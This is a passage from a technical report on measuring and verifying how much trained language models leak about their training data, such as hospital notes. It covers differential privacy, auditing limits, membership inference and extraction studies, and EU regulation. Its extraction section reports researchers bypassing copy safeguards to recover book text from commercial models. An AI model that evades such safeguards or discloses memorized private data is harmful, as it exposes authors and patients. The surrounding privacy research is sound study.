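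Once the totals are public, changing one person's entry would contradict them, so an observer can already rule out the one-record changes that differential privacy relies on. The noisy release still adds little to what an observer who knows all the other records can learn. The loss of privacy comes from combining that release with the exact totals.

### Copies, relatives and people in many documents

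Text records are often linked in this way. Suppose the hospital's system stores the same discharge letter twice, and the model memorizes it word for word. Once one copy is known, the release reveals nothing more about the other, so I(Xᵢ;R | X₋ᵢ) = 0 for both copies. If a tester removed one copy and retrained the model, it would still output the letter. By either measure, neither copy leaks anything, even though any user can read the letter.

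The hospital can delete exact duplicates before training. It is much harder to find a note that a doctor copied forward and edited, a summary that repeats the diagnosis in other words, or a translation.

Making the patient the privacy unit solves this only for documents filed under that patient. A note in a woman's file might record that her husband has HIV, and a referral letter about one patient might mention another. To cover everything about a person, the hospital would have to find every passage that refers to them, including those that don't use their name. A developer training on web text would have to do this for billions of people.

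Relatives pose a different problem, because a record about only one person can still reveal something about another. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a gene variant, and each child of a carrier has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it. If the model reveals that a woman carries the variant, her son's chance of carrying it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The son may never have been a patient there, in which case he has no record to withdraw.

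If a patient's note was the only source of a detail, a model retrained without that note can't learn the detail from the hospital's data. But removing the note doesn't affect what the model learns from her relatives' notes or from a second copy of her own. Differential privacy gives nearly the same protection without removing the note, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning the detail from those other records either.

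Several researchers have proposed adding more noise to cover these links. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) lists group, dependent and inferential versions of differential privacy, which set the noise according to how strongly the records are correlated. In the valley, the health authority could treat each village as one unit and increase the typical noise from 10 to 1,000. This would limit the effect of any one village, but the count would still leak about 4.3 bits because the villages are also correlated with each other. The authority would have to enlarge the group until it covered the whole valley.

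Correlated data also causes problems for methods that rely on an attacker's uncertainty. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, shows that two privacy definitions for attackers with partial knowledge have undesirable consequences when the data is correlated, and proposes a causal version to avoid the most direct of these problems.

### When the estimated distribution is wrong

The zero-leakage methods can account for correlations only if the hospital knows them. In the age example, suppose the true HIV rate in the oldest band is 7%, not the 3% the hospital estimated from a sample. The hospital publishes whether each patient is in the middle band and certifies that this leaks nothing.

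In fact, the chance of HIV is 2% in the middle band and 4% in the other two combined, with an overall rate of 3.33%. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no fact with probability p, the leakage is

I(S;R) = h(0.0333) − ⅓h(0.02) − ⅔h(0.04)
≈ 0.2108 − 0.2087
≈ 0.002 bits

This leak is small, but the certificate is false. Patients outside the middle band now appear twice as likely to have HIV as those inside it. The hospital could easily make this mistake. If it had only 100 patients in the oldest band and the true rate there was 7%, it would see three or fewer cases about 7% of the time.

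A change in medical practice could do far more damage. Suppose that 1% of patients take a certain drug whether or not they have HIV, so the hospital safely leaves the drug's name in its release. The drug then becomes a standard HIV treatment, and 90% of patients with HIV take it, while the rate among other patients stays at 1%. If 1% of patients have HIV, seeing the drug's name in a patient's record now raises the probability that the patient has HIV to 48%. The release leaks 0.05 of the 0.08 bits of entropy in HIV status, even though the hospital's original estimate was accurate.

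Salamatian, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Managing your Private and Public Data*, bound the effect of such mistakes. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true joint probabilities. If d is at most ½, the actual leakage differs from the calculated leakage by no more than

3d log₂(number of secret values × number of data values / d)

In the age example, d is 0.027 and there are two secret values and three data values, so the bound is 0.63 bits. That is three times the entropy of HIV status, so it guarantees nothing. d would have to be about 0.0002 to bring the bound below 0.01 bits. The hospital could be 99% sure of this with about 340 million patients, by a standard sampling bound that Grosse and colleagues use. The actual leak is 0.002 bits, far below the first bound, but the hospital couldn't calculate it without knowing the true rates.

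Salamatian and colleagues also tested the method on about 50,000 people in the American census, hiding whether each person's income was above $50,000 while releasing their age, education and gender. Unaltered, these three facts leaked 0.142 bits about income. Erasing an average of one fact reduced the leakage to about 0.025 bits, and erasing an average of 1.5 reduced it to zero. They had many people for each combination of values, so their estimate was probably good.

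In their other, harder example, they hid the political party of 1,218 people while releasing which of 50 television programs each person liked. There are about 10¹⁵ possible lists of likes, far too many to estimate the probability of each from 1,218 people, so they first grouped similar lists. They report perfect privacy with 15% distortion, but the finding of zero leakage depends on the distribution they estimated.

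The method also assumes that people who disclose both their secrets and their data are representative of those who don't. A hospital would face the same problem if it estimated HIV rates only from patients who agreed to share their status.

*Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (Wang, Vo and colleagues, 2017) measures privacy by how accurately an observer can reconstruct functions of the secret. With n samples, the gap between the intended and actual guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The gap also depends on the number of possible values and the probability of the rarest ones, so patients with unusual records make the guarantee harder to establish.

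A hospital can instead design a release for every distribution that is reasonably close to its estimate. For example, suppose it wants to release a yes-or-no fact with some random error, and it estimates that half of its patients have the condition. No answer may multiply the probability of either value by more than 1.5. Grosse and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| What the hospital knows | How often the released answer is true |
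|---|---|
| Exactly half have the condition | 75% |
| Between 45% and 55% have it | 72% |
| Nothing about the rate | 60% |

The last row is the same as differential privacy applied to each person's answer separately. Knowledge of the distribution therefore buys accuracy, and for a single yes-or-no fact it is cheap: by the same sampling bound, about 1,060 patients are enough to be 99% sure that the estimate is within five percentage points. (Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz also suggest designing for a set of priors, and they grant that needing no prior is an advantage of differential privacy.)

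### Why nobody has the distribution for text

None of this carries over easily to a language model. If a note has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible values, the sampling bound that requires 1,060 patients for a yes-or-no fact requires about 10⁵⁰² notes. A hospital will almost never see the same long note twice by chance, so it learns very little from counting how often each one occurs.

A language model could provide an estimate, because it assigns a probability to every text. But an estimate that predicts ordinary sentences well may still be badly wrong about the rare combinations of details that identify a patient. The sampling bounds also don't apply to such an estimate, since they cover estimates made by counting.

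For each note, the hospital would also have to know everyone the note mentions or implies something about, and which facts about them are secret. Nobody has this information for text on the web. Collecting it would require a database of billions of people's secrets, which would threaten privacy more than most models trained on the text.

Even with unlimited storage, the web wouldn't provide the independent samples that these bounds require. People copy, quote, translate and answer one another, and they write about new people and events every day. Grosse and colleagues also assume that the list of possible values is known and fixed, but future notes may mention a drug or disease that doesn't exist yet.

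### Protecting what is hard to guess

Pointwise maximal leakage, the measure behind Saeidian and colleagues' 2023 proposal to hide only what is hard to guess, is probably the best repair so far, because it needs a much less detailed description of the data. For an output r and a secret S, it is

ℓ(S → r) = ln max over s of [P(S = s | R = r) / P(S = s)]

An output's leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value of the secret, and the same limit applies to every feature of the secret. A release satisfies the guarantee at level ε if the leakage of every output is below ε. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that judging each output separately prevents an average from hiding a rare but revealing output.

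The main theorem concerns features that are hard to guess, meaning their most likely value has a probability below e^(−ε). If the guarantee holds under the true distribution, no output can make such a feature certain, because multiplying a probability below e^(−ε) by e^ε gives less than one.

The theorem extends this to observers with other beliefs. An output settles a feature for an observer only if every data set that could have produced it has the same value of that feature. This depends on which data sets are possible, not on how likely the observer thinks they are. An output that leaves a feature uncertain under the true distribution therefore also leaves it uncertain for every observer who hasn't ruled out any data set that is actually possible.

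The hospital also doesn't need to know the exact distribution. It can specify a set of distributions and design the release for all of them, and the guarantee holds if the set contains the true one. For example, a count with Laplace noise at ε = 1 can multiply a probability by up to 2.7. If the hospital can assume that patients are independent and that each has the same chance, between 30% and 70%, of having the property it counts, the limit falls to 1.8.

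Some questions may be safe to answer without noise. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, each with a 30% to 70% chance of being a woman, independently of the others, and a user asks whether more than 200 are women. The answer is almost certainly yes, so a truthful "yes" reveals practically nothing. A "no" would reveal much more, but its probability is below 1 in 100 billion. Differential privacy would forbid answering without noise, because one patient could change the answer if the count were 200.

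However, the protection for observers with different beliefs is much weaker than it first appears. Suppose there are six equally common diagnoses, and the release names the right one in five cases out of six. Otherwise it names one of four wrong diagnoses, but never the fifth. No output multiplies a probability by more than 5, so someone who starts with the true distribution can become at most 83% certain. If differential privacy limited the ratio between any two diagnoses to 5, the release could name the right one only half the time.

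An observer's side information might put two diagnoses at 49.5% each, leaving 1% for the other four. If the release names one of the two and could never have named it for a patient with the other, the observer becomes 99.9% sure of it. The theorem still holds because the observer isn't certain. If the observer had completely ruled out the other four diagnoses, the theorem wouldn't apply, and the release would make the observer certain.

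*Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Song and Oechtering, 2026) uses such impossible outputs to improve a release's worst-case utility. A hospital could use them to ensure that its release never confuses two diagnoses whose treatments are dangerous to mix up. But these outputs also let a well-informed observer rule out possibilities, which differential privacy with δ = 0 never allows.

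The theorem doesn't cover facts that are easy to guess. For a factor of 5, this includes every yes-or-no fact, because one answer always has a probability of at least 50%. The factor still limits what an output reveals about a rare diagnosis, but at an HIV clinic where 95% of patients have the virus, an output could make an observer certain that a particular patient has it. By this measure the disclosure is small, because a good guesser was already almost sure, though the patient may not have told anyone that they attend the clinic.

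As with differential privacy, long and unpredictable details are much better protected. If a model's outputs make the best guess at a random eight-digit patient number five times as likely to be correct, the chance of guessing it is still 1 in 20 million.

Correlated records remain a problem unless the declared distributions include the correlations. If the hospital declares only distributions with independent patients and limits the leakage about each record, the condition is the same as differential privacy, and the valley example applies again. If it declares every possible distribution, it has to hide the whole data set, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. A useful guarantee needs a set of distributions between these two extremes, based on knowledge of how patients' records are correlated.

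Follow-up work has mostly covered simpler data than text. Grosse and colleagues treat secrets that can take only a limited number of values, and *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) treats published tables of counts. To apply the measure to its model, the hospital would need a set of distributions that it could show contains the true distribution of its notes. It would then have to bound the effect of training under every distribution in that set.

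## Whether low leakage can be verified in a deployed model

All the guarantees discussed so far depend on how someone built the release or trained the model. Most deployed models have no such guarantee because their developers trained them in the ordinary way. A hospital with such a model, or an outside inspector, can only examine the finished product.

### The limit set by the length of the answer

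One bound holds for any model. An answer can't carry more information than a text of its length has room for, so if R is L tokens long and the vocabulary has K tokens,

I(D;R) ≤ H(R) ≤ L log₂ K

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each token has room for 16.6 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can reveal at most about 16,600 bits about the training data. This is true for every prior and every training method, as long as the observer sees only the text. (Some services also return the probabilities of the tokens, which can carry much more.)

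The bound is far too high to protect an individual patient. A nine-digit identification number has 30 bits, which fit in two tokens, and a diagnosis may fit in one. The bound works better against bulk copying. If each of the 378,035 family-practice notes had 1,661 bits, as in the earlier example, an outsider would need at least 37,800 answers of 1,000 tokens to obtain them all. Real notes are more predictable, so fewer answers might be enough. The bound is also useful if the hospital restricts the answers, since a model that can only output "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit per question.

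The leakage adds up over many questions. By the chain rule, the total for k answers is

I(D;R₁,…,Rₖ) = Σ I(D;Rᵢ | R₁,…,Rᵢ₋₁)

even if the observer chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. With 30 truthful yes-or-no answers, an observer can find a nine-digit number by halving the range of possibilities each time. Noise only slows this down. An answer that is right 60% of the time carries just 0.029 bits about a fair bit, but the majority of 101 such answers is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent.

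Adaptive questions also make a model harder to test. An inspector usually works from a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker can use each answer to choose the next question, and may get text that none of the inspector's prompts would have produced.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose an inspector attacks the model and ends up with a guess G about a secret S. The guess depends on S only through the release R, so by the data-processing inequality,

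I(S;G) ≤ I(S;R)

A successful attack therefore proves a minimum level of leakage. If it correctly guesses a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 75% of the time, the release leaks at least 0.19 bits of information about it. An attack that does no better than chance proves only that the leakage is at least zero, which is true of every model.

Rare leaks are easy to miss. Suppose that one query in a million makes the model output a patient's note. The chance that 100,000 random queries all miss it is

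(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

The inspector would need about 3 million queries without a leak to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day would release the note about once a day. Attackers also don't choose their queries at random. If the trigger is the patient's name and the date of their last visit, a relative who knows both could get the note on the first attempt.

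Differential privacy lets researchers see how large the gap between a test and the truth can be, because a proof gives an upper limit to compare with the test's lower one. If an attack detects a fraction t of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flags a fraction f of those that weren't, the definition requires t ≤ e^ε f + δ. So

ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f)

*UniAud* (2025) compares such audits for training runs with a proved ε of 4. The best earlier audits found an ε of about 1.3 when they used only the model's outputs, and about 2.2 when they had access to the training process itself. A proved ε of 4 means that one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 55, while the audited values correspond to factors of 3.7 and 9. The audits alone can't show whether this gap exists because the proof overstates the leakage or because the attacks are too weak.

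There is some evidence that the attacks are too weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an optimization method for designing better canaries for image models. In some tests, these canaries raised the measured minimum several times over, although the gains were less consistent at an ε of 1. For language models, the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that choosing tokens at random nearly doubles the risk of leakage compared with always taking the most likely one. An inspector who tested the model only with the most likely tokens would therefore underestimate the leakage.

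### What samples can't establish

An inspector might hope to estimate the mutual information directly, without relying on a particular attack. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that this doesn't work in general. Suppose a method takes N samples of a secret and a release, and reports a minimum level of leakage that is correct with 99% confidence whatever the distribution. Then, with a probability of at least 96%, the method reports no more than

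2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples this is 33 nats, or 47 bits. To show that a model had leaked a whole 1,661-bit note, the method would need about 10²⁴⁹ samples.

A related proof in the same paper shows where the logarithm comes from. Let p be the distribution of real pairs of secret and release, and q that of unconnected pairs, so that the mutual information is the KL divergence between them, as in the proof for PAC privacy. Suppose the inspector knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. Consider also a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence between p and the mixture is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture include none from p, and then they look exactly like draws from q. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore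 can't report more than ln N.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published theorem claiming that MINE, a popular neural-network estimator, needs only a moderate number of samples. They propose another estimator that can measure large amounts of information fairly well in practice, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound on the true amount.

The hospital needs a maximum, which rare events make even harder to measure. A training process might store the whole data set in the weights once in a million runs and otherwise store nothing. At 1,661 bits per family-practice note, its average leakage would be about 628 bits. There is a 37% chance that a million training runs would include no run that stored the data.

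Testing for exact independence looks easier, since the inspector only has to distinguish zero from more than zero. But a finite number of samples can't rule out a very weak dependence, so the inspector has to set a tolerance d, the smallest total difference in probabilities worth detecting. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, found the number of samples the best possible test needs. If the release has n possible values and the secret has m, with n at least as large as m, the number is proportional to the larger of

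√(nm)/d² and n^(2/3) m^(1/3)/d^(4/3)

For a yes-or-no secret, a yes-or-no answer and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 20,000 samples, ignoring a constant factor. It rises to about 4.5 million if the answer is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and to about 10³³⁶ if the answer is 100 tokens. Even a model within the tolerance could disclose the secret in 0.9% of its answers.

The inspector could test one feature of the answer instead, such as whether it mentions a certain drug. That needs far fewer samples, but it misses any dependence in the rest of the text.

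Each of these samples also needs a new secret. To test whether a model's answers depend on a patient's note, the inspector has to compare models trained with different versions of it, so each sample may require a whole training run. Researchers avoid repeated training by independently including or excluding each of many records at random and then training once, as in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. The result describes the records on average, so it can miss one patient whose notes the model has memorized completely.

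### Checking a claim of differential privacy from outside

The same difficulty arises when a company claims to have used differential privacy but keeps its software secret. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) studies an inspector who can choose data sets, run the company's algorithm on them and look at the outputs. For a language model, each such query requires a full training run.

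"Property Testing for Differential Privacy" proves that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose that r runs on each data set are enough to accept private algorithms and reject those that clearly fall short. Then, for every algorithm that clearly falls short, there are two data sets differing in one record that r runs on each are enough to tell apart. A strong guarantee has to exclude leaks that would take very many runs to notice, so checking it also takes very many runs.

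If the inspector knows nothing about how the algorithm works, no number of runs can verify ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, because an unlikely output might occur for one of the two data sets being compared and never for the other, and the inspector might never see it. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that, in general, no test is even guaranteed to disprove a false claim of this kind.

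With δ above zero, verification is possible, but the number of runs required grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs and with the inverse square of the error the inspector can tolerate in δ. To check δ to within 10⁻⁸, the inspector would need on the order of 10¹⁶ training runs for each data set. A description of the algorithm, even an untrusted one, reduces the number of runs, but not nearly enough for a model with a billion weights.

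Verification is hard even with access to the source code. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) cites a proof that checking whether an arbitrary program is differentially private belongs to a class of problems that nobody expects to solve with a fast general method. It also warns that people usually write privacy proofs by hand and make mistakes, and that software can leak because real computers only approximate the continuous noise in the proofs. So a proof has to cover a particular training method, as the one for DP-SGD does, and somebody still has to check that the software implements that method correctly. Tests help with this check, since a measured ε above the proved one reveals a mistake.

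### Membership inference on language models

For models trained without a privacy guarantee, the evidence about leakage comes from attacks, and good experiments have only recently become available. Many earlier experiments compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognizing that a text was recent, without learning anything from the model about its training.

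In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed such clues from a test of the open OLMo 2 models by matching training texts and unused texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words of a text, without access to the model, then did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The best of 18 membership attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts again, some scores moved by as much as 0.42. A hospital that tested its model on badly matched notes could therefore get a very misleading score.

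Collections of curated math problems were also much easier to detect than ordinary web pages. Average scores rose as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights, then leveled off at 32 billion.

The attacks in that benchmark don't need a second model for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a stronger attack that uses reference models and takes much more computation. They trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Under typical training conditions, the AUROC stayed below 0.7, and larger models weren't consistently easier to attack. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74.

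They also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect a text and how easily the attacker could extract it. A hospital therefore can't use a good result on one test as evidence about the other.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest experiment so far. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the official pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The developer had already released a model from the same run without the insertions, so they could see almost exactly what one document had changed.

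For new documents inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUROC of 0.767. The next table shows how many inserted documents the researchers could detect at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives the lowest ε that would allow this result, using the formula above with δ = 0 and ignoring sampling error.

| Method of comparison | Inserted documents detected | Minimum ε |
|---|---|---|
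| Simple, one threshold for all sources | 3.8% | 1.3 |
| Standardized for each token, one threshold | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| Simple, separate threshold for each source | 16.5% | 2.8 |
| Standardized, separate thresholds | 31.4% | 3.4 |

All four rows describe the same model and the same documents. An auditor who used only the first row might report a fairly good privacy level of 1.3, even though the model's developers never used differential privacy.

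These figures also come from attacks that used a comparison model no real attacker would have. A model trained by the same recipe, with the data in a different order, gave 92% of the improvement over chance. Without a comparison model, the attacks stayed within 0.07 of chance.

Even a rate of 3.8% can be damaging, depending on what the attacker knew beforehand. If half the candidates were in the training data, about 79% of the documents the attack flagged would have been there, compared with about 4% if only one in a hundred candidates was.

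The experiment also shows why the matched pairs were necessary. After the insertions, the model gave higher probabilities even to scientific papers that the researchers hadn't inserted, by 0.042 nats per token on average. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 nats more. Most of their gain therefore came from general knowledge about such papers, which is part of W, and a tester without the matched papers could have mistaken it for memorization.

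Several documents together are much easier to detect than one. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A family-practice patient's file, with its 14 or so notes, might therefore be detectable even if no single note is detectable alone. The comparison is rough, because the inserted copies averaged about 5,400 tokens, probably much longer than most notes. The attacker would also need similar notes that the hospital hadn't used for training.

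Inserting the same paper repeatedly also had a strong effect, and most papers became individually detectable after four to eight copies. The official further training that turns OLMo into a chatbot removed only 11% of an insertion's average effect.

### Extraction

A patient may care less about membership than about whether outsiders can read the note. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. These systems had safeguards against copying, and the researchers could see only their answers. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. These were their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

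| System | Share of the book recovered | Researchers had to bypass safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between systems, so the table isn't a ranking of their safety. A famous book also appears many times on the web, while a hospital note usually doesn't. But the results show that a model's refusal to copy a text doesn't mean the text is absent from its weights.

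*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell whether a model memorized a passage or could have predicted it without seeing it. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the passage, then does the same for similar passages that weren't in its training data. The passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher than that of nearly all these controls. The controls make a big difference for short passages. Given the preceding text, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it had seen and 1.8% of those it hadn't, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictability.

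With N controls, the test can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 controls. More importantly for the hospital, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so if a note doesn't pass the threshold, the tester has learned nothing about whether the model memorized it.

Cooper and colleagues found memorized text that ordinary prompting would almost never reveal. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave 50-token passages a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, which was still too high to explain without memorization. At a billion attempts per second, such a passage would appear about once in 30 billion years. Someone can calculate its probability directly, but only if they have both the weights and the passage. This kind of memorization probably does little harm when people can only use the model through chat, but it means that the weights can't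 be certified to contain nothing about the text.

Later training can also make memorized text easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three models on 200 email addresses belonging to employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public. They excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 general-knowledge questions with no personal data, and tested them again.

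The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced 31 of the 200 addresses before this training and 74 after it. It refused just as often as before, and a small general-knowledge test was used to check that the training hadn't damaged it. In the detailed results for the smallest model, recall of made-up addresses stayed at zero throughout, so that model hadn't simply become more willing to guess. The experiment covers only one kind of data from one company. Even so, a hospital that tested its model and then trained it on something unrelated would have to repeat the tests.

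Models can also leak secrets from their context, the text they are given when they answer. Two 2026 papers showed that secret numbers could be recovered from answers that never mentioned them: *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, by Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, and *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, by Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues. Because the secrets were in the context rather than the training data, these results don't measure what a model's weights reveal about its training records.

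### Information that a limited attacker can use

Mutual information counts everything an attacker with unlimited computing power could learn, which makes it hard to measure and means it sometimes overstates what a real attacker could learn. For example, if the hospital published a 1,661-bit note encrypted with a 128-bit key, then by Shannon's argument the ciphertext would leave at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the note, so it would leak at least 1,533 bits. But an attacker who can't try 2¹²⁸ keys, and has no better way to break the cipher, would learn practically nothing.

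One alternative is to measure only the information that a limited attacker can use. Choose a set 𝒱 of prediction methods, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Let H_𝒱(S|R) be the lowest average log loss with which any method in the set can predict S from R, and let H_𝒱(S) be the lowest without R. The usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(R → S) = H_𝒱(S) − H_𝒱(S|R)

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 is small enough, an inspector can estimate usable information from a realistic number of samples, because patterns that no method in 𝒱 could exploit don't count. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved for mutual information then doesn't apply. Usable information is also closer to what most people worry about, which is an attack somebody could actually carry out.

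The drawback is that usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose a release contains two independent fair bits, A and B, and the secret is A⊕B. A classifier that adds weighted bits can't predict the secret better than chance, so the usable information for such classifiers is zero. If somebody computes A⊕B and adds it to the release, the usable information becomes one bit. This calculation uses only the original release, but it is outside the set the classifiers are permitted, so it lets them read a secret they couldn't read before. Linear concept-erasure methods have the same weakness.

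Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment is a more realistic example. Their extra training used no Enron emails, so by the data-processing inequality it couldn't add information about those emails to the weights. But it more than doubled the number of addresses someone could get by simply asking the model.

This is a serious problem for a certificate, because a hospital can't control what others do with a model after its release. Cohen and colleagues argue that a release regulators treat as unrelated to a person should stay unrelated after any further processing. Otherwise, people could publish data as anonymous and find out later that it wasn't. The hospital could enlarge 𝒱 to include every kind of further training and every computer that might exist during its patients' lifetimes. But then it would have no practical way to find the best attack in 𝒱, so it would again have only a minimum for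 the leakage.

### What regulators ask for

European regulators use a standard closer to usable information than to zero leakage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set out in Opinion 28/2024 when an AI model counts as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not (EDPB, 2024). Authorities must judge each case separately and consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

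This condition is weaker than independence. It allows a small, unspecified risk and does not cover attacks that nobody is reasonably likely to attempt. It also concerns personal data about people in the training set, so a model can meet it while revealing that smoking causes cancer, even if that harms Mary.

However, a model can have zero leakage by some definitions and still fail the EDPB's test for queries. The PAC-private text generator hid which records the researchers had chosen but still produced the canary. If the canary had been a patient's diagnosis, the guarantee about membership wouldn't have shown whether the generator passed that test. The family-practice model, which often copied from patients' notes, would almost certainly fail too.

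The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organization has to show evidence that attacks can't extract personal data from its model. Failed attacks can support a claim that the model resists the methods people are likely to use today, if the tests include strong attacks and the organization repeats them after further training. But failed attacks can't show that the leakage is zero. A proof of differential privacy would help more with long passages than with a diagnosis that is easy to guess.

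In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Under this definition, whether data is personal would depend on whether the organization holding it can identify the people in it. The IAPP reports that the Commission pointed to a court ruling from that September on data with names replaced by codes. In the terms used here, leakage would depend on each holder's side information. The hospital's weights might then count as personal data for a clinic that knows its patients' appointment dates but not for a stranger.

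The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, dropped the new definition in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated February 20. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a revised text of May 21 also left the definition out, and the privacy part of the package was still before the Council in June 2026. Neither version would have required zero leakage.

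The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on evaluating claims of differential privacy. NIST advises evaluators to examine the privacy unit as well as ε, and the software and the handling of the raw data as well as the mathematics. VaultGemma's ε of 2 would therefore mean little without its privacy unit. The guidance doesn't require zero leakage, since every useful differentially private model has an ε or a δ above zero. It applies only when a developer has a guarantee to evaluate, so it offers no way to certify a model trained without one.
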